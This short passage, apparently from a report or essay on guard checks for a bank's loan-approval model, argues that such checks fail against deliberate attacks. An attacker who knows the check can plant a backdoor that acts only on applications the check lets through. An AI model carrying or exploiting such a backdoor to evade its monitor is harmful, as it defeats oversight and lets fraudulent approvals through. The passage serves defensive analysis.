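The argument for guards is weakest against a deliberate attack. The calculation above treats the check's misses as unrelated to the model's mistakes, but an attacker who knows the check can plant a backdoor that acts only on applications the check lets through. The check would then stop none of the attacker's approvals, and the bank would have to look for the backdoor in the weights or the training data.
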